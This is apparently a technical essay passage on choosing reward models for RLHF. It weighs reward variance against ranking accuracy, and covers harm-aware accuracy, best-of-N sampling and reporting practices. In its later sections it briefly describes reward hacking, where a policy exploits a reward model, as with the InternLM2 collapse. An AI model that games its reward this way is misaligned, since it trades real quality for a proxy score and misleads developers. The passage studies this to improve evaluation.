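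A fairer test of variance compares reward models that are about equally accurate. GRM-Llama and RM-Tulu differ in accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points on every policy's responses. The model with higher variance gave the larger ground-truth gain in six of the nine cases. But in all six it was also at least as accurate on the policy's responses, so even this comparison can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy.

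### Why the best reward model changes with the policy

Razin and colleagues present the experiment mainly as support for their theorem that different starting policies need different reward models. The best reward model did change with the starting policy. RM-Tulu was clearly best for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, with a gain of 0.320 against 0.280 for the runner-up. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, GRM-Llama was best and RM-Tulu came last.

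In the theorem, the best reward model changes from one policy to another because the ranking of reward models by variance changes. In the experiment, that ranking stayed mostly the same. GRM-Gemma had the lowest variance for all six policies and RM-Gemma the highest, and only the middle two swapped places. The experiment therefore supports the practical advice to test a reward model with the policy it will train, but it gives little evidence that variance is why the best reward model changes.

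*RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the original benchmark, suggests another reason. It found that a reward model's performance in RLHF depends on whether it comes from the same model lineage as the policy. GRM-Llama did well with the instruction-tuned Llama policies, which fits this finding, but it was also the best reward model for Pythia-2.8B, which belongs to a different family.

The GRPO runs also make it unclear how variance affects the proxy gain. The researchers apparently sampled two responses per prompt, as in the RLOO runs. With two responses, GRPO uses only the sign of the difference in net reward, so a wider gap doesn't produce a larger update. Yet the proxy gains for Pythia-1B were similar to those under RLOO, and in the same order. A likely explanation is that each proxy gain is measured on the reward model's own normalized scale, which also weakened the controlled result.

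### Thirteen reward models and harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 13 public reward models and four policies: two instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 models, OLMo-2-1B-SFT and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained with RLOO for two passes over about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, with four responses per prompt and β = 0.01. They again used ArmoRM as the ground truth.

Their aim was to improve ranking accuracy by ignoring mistakes that do little damage. As their theory shows, a response usually loses probability if its reward is below the policy's average for the prompt. Harm-aware accuracy therefore counts a pair as correct if

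reward of the rejected response < the larger of (reward of the chosen response, policy's average reward).

Suppose the policy's average reward on a prompt is 0.7, and the reward model gives the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training should make both responses less likely. If the rejected response scored 0.9 instead, both measures would count it as an error. The researchers estimated the policy's average from ten sampled responses per prompt. They also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce, but this didn't consistently help.

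Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the ground-truth gain than ordinary accuracy did. The pattern was similar with another dataset, another ground-truth model, and a GPT model judging the trained policies. But the correlations in the main experiment were all below 0.4, and some were negative.

The next table gives the published figures for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Regret is the share of the largest available gain that a developer would lose by picking the highest-scoring reward model.

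| Measure | Rank correlation with ground-truth gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training prompts | 0.14 | 26% |
| Harm-aware accuracy on the training prompts | 0.29 | 0% |
| Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* | −0.24 | 28% |

Harm-aware accuracy ranked the best of the 13 reward models first, but its ranking of the full set was poor. The *RewardBench 2* row uses ArmoRM's preferences instead of the benchmark's own labels, so its poor result comes from the choice of prompts and responses rather than disagreement over which answers are good.

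InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ordered 82.8% of the training pairs correctly. Training with it raised the ground-truth reward of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.22, yet lowered that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.95, with a large drop in all three runs. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this drop either, since at least four reward models with lower harm-aware accuracy for the 1B policy raised its ground-truth reward by more than 0.3.

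Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy, but it doesn't measure the spread of rewards. It only compares rewards for the same prompt, so multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 0.001 leaves it unchanged. The shrunken copy of ArmoRM from the controlled experiment would still score 100%. The measure can also overrate a reward model when the policy is better than the responses in the dataset. Most rejected responses then score below the policy's average, and the reward model gets credit for them regardless of how it orders them.

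This study tested four versions of ranking accuracy as predictors, but not reward variance. Its 13 reward models would make a good test of whether reward variance predicts results, because the study normalized rewards by batch, which preserves differences in within-prompt spread.

The two studies share three reward models and two policies, so they allow a very small version of that test. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Razin and colleagues measured variances of 0.320 for RM-Gemma, 0.301 for GRM-Llama and 0.279 for RM-Tulu. In the later study, the gains from these models were 0.329, 0.374 and 0.273. RM-Gemma had the lowest accuracy of all 13 reward models but the second-largest gain, which is consistent with high variance helping. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RM-Gemma again had the highest variance of the three but gave the smallest gain.

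### How well accuracy predicts results elsewhere

Before the theory of reward variance, researchers had already observed that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better language model. Razin and colleagues credit this observation to several studies, including Chen and colleagues' *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that accuracy had a weak positive correlation with policy performance, and that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. How the researchers measured accuracy also significantly affected how well it predicted performance.

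A commonly cited range for the correlation, 0.08 to 0.31, comes from *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025). In it, Rezk, Pan and colleagues studied reward models fitted to individual users, using reward-guided decoding rather than RLHF. This method leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and chooses each next token by adding its log-probability to λ times its reward. They then checked whether this combined score ranked the user's preferred response above the other one. The figures are Kendall rank correlations on TLDR, a dataset of summaries, although Raj attributes them to Pref-LaMP, a benchmark from the same paper. On PRISM the range was 0.17 to 0.29.

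Reward scale may explain part of this weak correlation. The weight λ plays the same role as 1/β, so the combined score depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability 3 lower than the other response's and a total reward 1 higher. At λ = 1, the combined score favours the wrong response. If all the rewards were ten times as large, it would favour the right one, although the reward model's own accuracy would be the same. Unless λ is tuned separately for each reward model, the results of the comparison depend on reward scale as well as on how well each model ranks responses.

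On Pref-LaMP, which includes text the users wrote themselves, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points led to almost identical output quality. This is more direct evidence that higher ranking accuracy can fail to improve generation, but again it concerns decoding rather than training.

Newer benchmarks check their rankings against trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with results from PPO, using measures that give the most weight to the top of the list, since developers mainly want to find the best model. It trains a single small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on the grounds that any difference in performance must then come from the reward model. This makes the comparison fair for that policy, but the ranking may not hold for a different or larger policy, because the best reward model for one policy can be the worst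 for another, as RM-Tulu was.

### Where accuracy still matters

The case for accuracy as a predictor of results is much stronger when developers don't train the policy. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so reward models P, Q and M from the earlier examples would select the same response from any set of samples, although their variances differ greatly.

Best-of-N has no β to interact with reward scale. The number of samples controls how far the output distribution moves from the original policy, with a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N (about 1.8 for N = 16) regardless of reward scale. This helps explain why scores on *RewardBench 2* strongly predicted best-of-N performance but had a more complicated relation to RLHF results. A developer who plans to use best-of-N can reasonably choose a reward model by accuracy, provided the test responses resemble those the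 policy will generate.

The main argument for accurate reward models in RLHF is that they limit reward hacking. Razin and colleagues accept this, and their theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. Its full version shows that at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others. Accuracy affects how much of the gain in proxy reward carries over to ground-truth reward. With Pythia-1B, the ground-truth gain was 55% of the proxy gain under GRM-Gemma but only 23% under RM-Gemma.

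The runs with public reward models were short, which should favour high variance, but RM-Gemma's inaccuracy had already outweighed that advantage for most of the policies. Among reward models that developers might choose, differences in how they rank responses seem to matter at least as much as differences in how widely they spread rewards. The InternLM2 collapse shows that a reward model with respectable accuracy can still be hacked, because accuracy is an average over pairs from a dataset and hacking depends on the particular responses the policy learns to produce.

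### What an evaluator could report

*Elephant in the Room* (2024) observed that few alignment studies reported how well their reward models performed. Studies now routinely report accuracy, but it doesn't measure how strongly a reward will change a given policy. A few additional figures would measure this. An EPIC distance wouldn't, since it ignores overall scale, and in robotics it barely predicted success among reasonable rewards.

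| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of rewards within each prompt, under the policy to be trained | Shows how far the reward model separates the responses that training will compare |
| How that spread varies across prompts | Reveals prompts with almost no signal, which an average can hide |
| β, and whether the code subtracts the penalty before or after normalizing | Sets the price of drift in units of reward |
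| What the code divides rewards by: nothing, a fixed number, the batch's spread or the group's | Determines which differences in scale reach the policy |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Helps show whether a strong push is in the right direction |

The spread of rewards is most useful when measured after any normalization and divided by β. In the RLOO runs by Razin and colleagues, the average within-prompt variance ranged from 0.249 to 0.644, so the standard deviation was between 10 and 16 times β. Shang and colleagues used a β of 0.01. If their normalized rewards had a similar spread, the ratio would be between 50 and 80, giving the reward about five times as much weight relative to the KL penalty, even though both papers describe their rewards as normalized. A difference of this size could change which reward model performs best, since a weaker penalty allows both more progress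 and more reward hacking.

These measurements take little compute compared with training. Razin and colleagues needed 5,000 responses from each policy to estimate the variance, while a single training run in the later study generated about 78,000. The same 5,000 responses can be reused for every candidate reward model, and they also provide the averages needed for harm-aware accuracy. Measuring accuracy on them takes more work, because someone has to label which responses are better.

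Evaluators with human preference labels could also check calibration by comparing the preferences predicted by the reward gaps with those labels. Thies, Bengs and colleagues found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) that calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy. They leave the effect of calibration on trained policies to future work.

These figures can help developers find problems before a run, but nothing here justifies ranking reward models by variance. If the reward spread is close to zero on many prompts, a developer can expect little progress on those prompts without group normalization, and amplified noise if it is used. If one reward model's ratio of spread to β is several times another's, the developer should adjust β or test several values of it before comparing the two.
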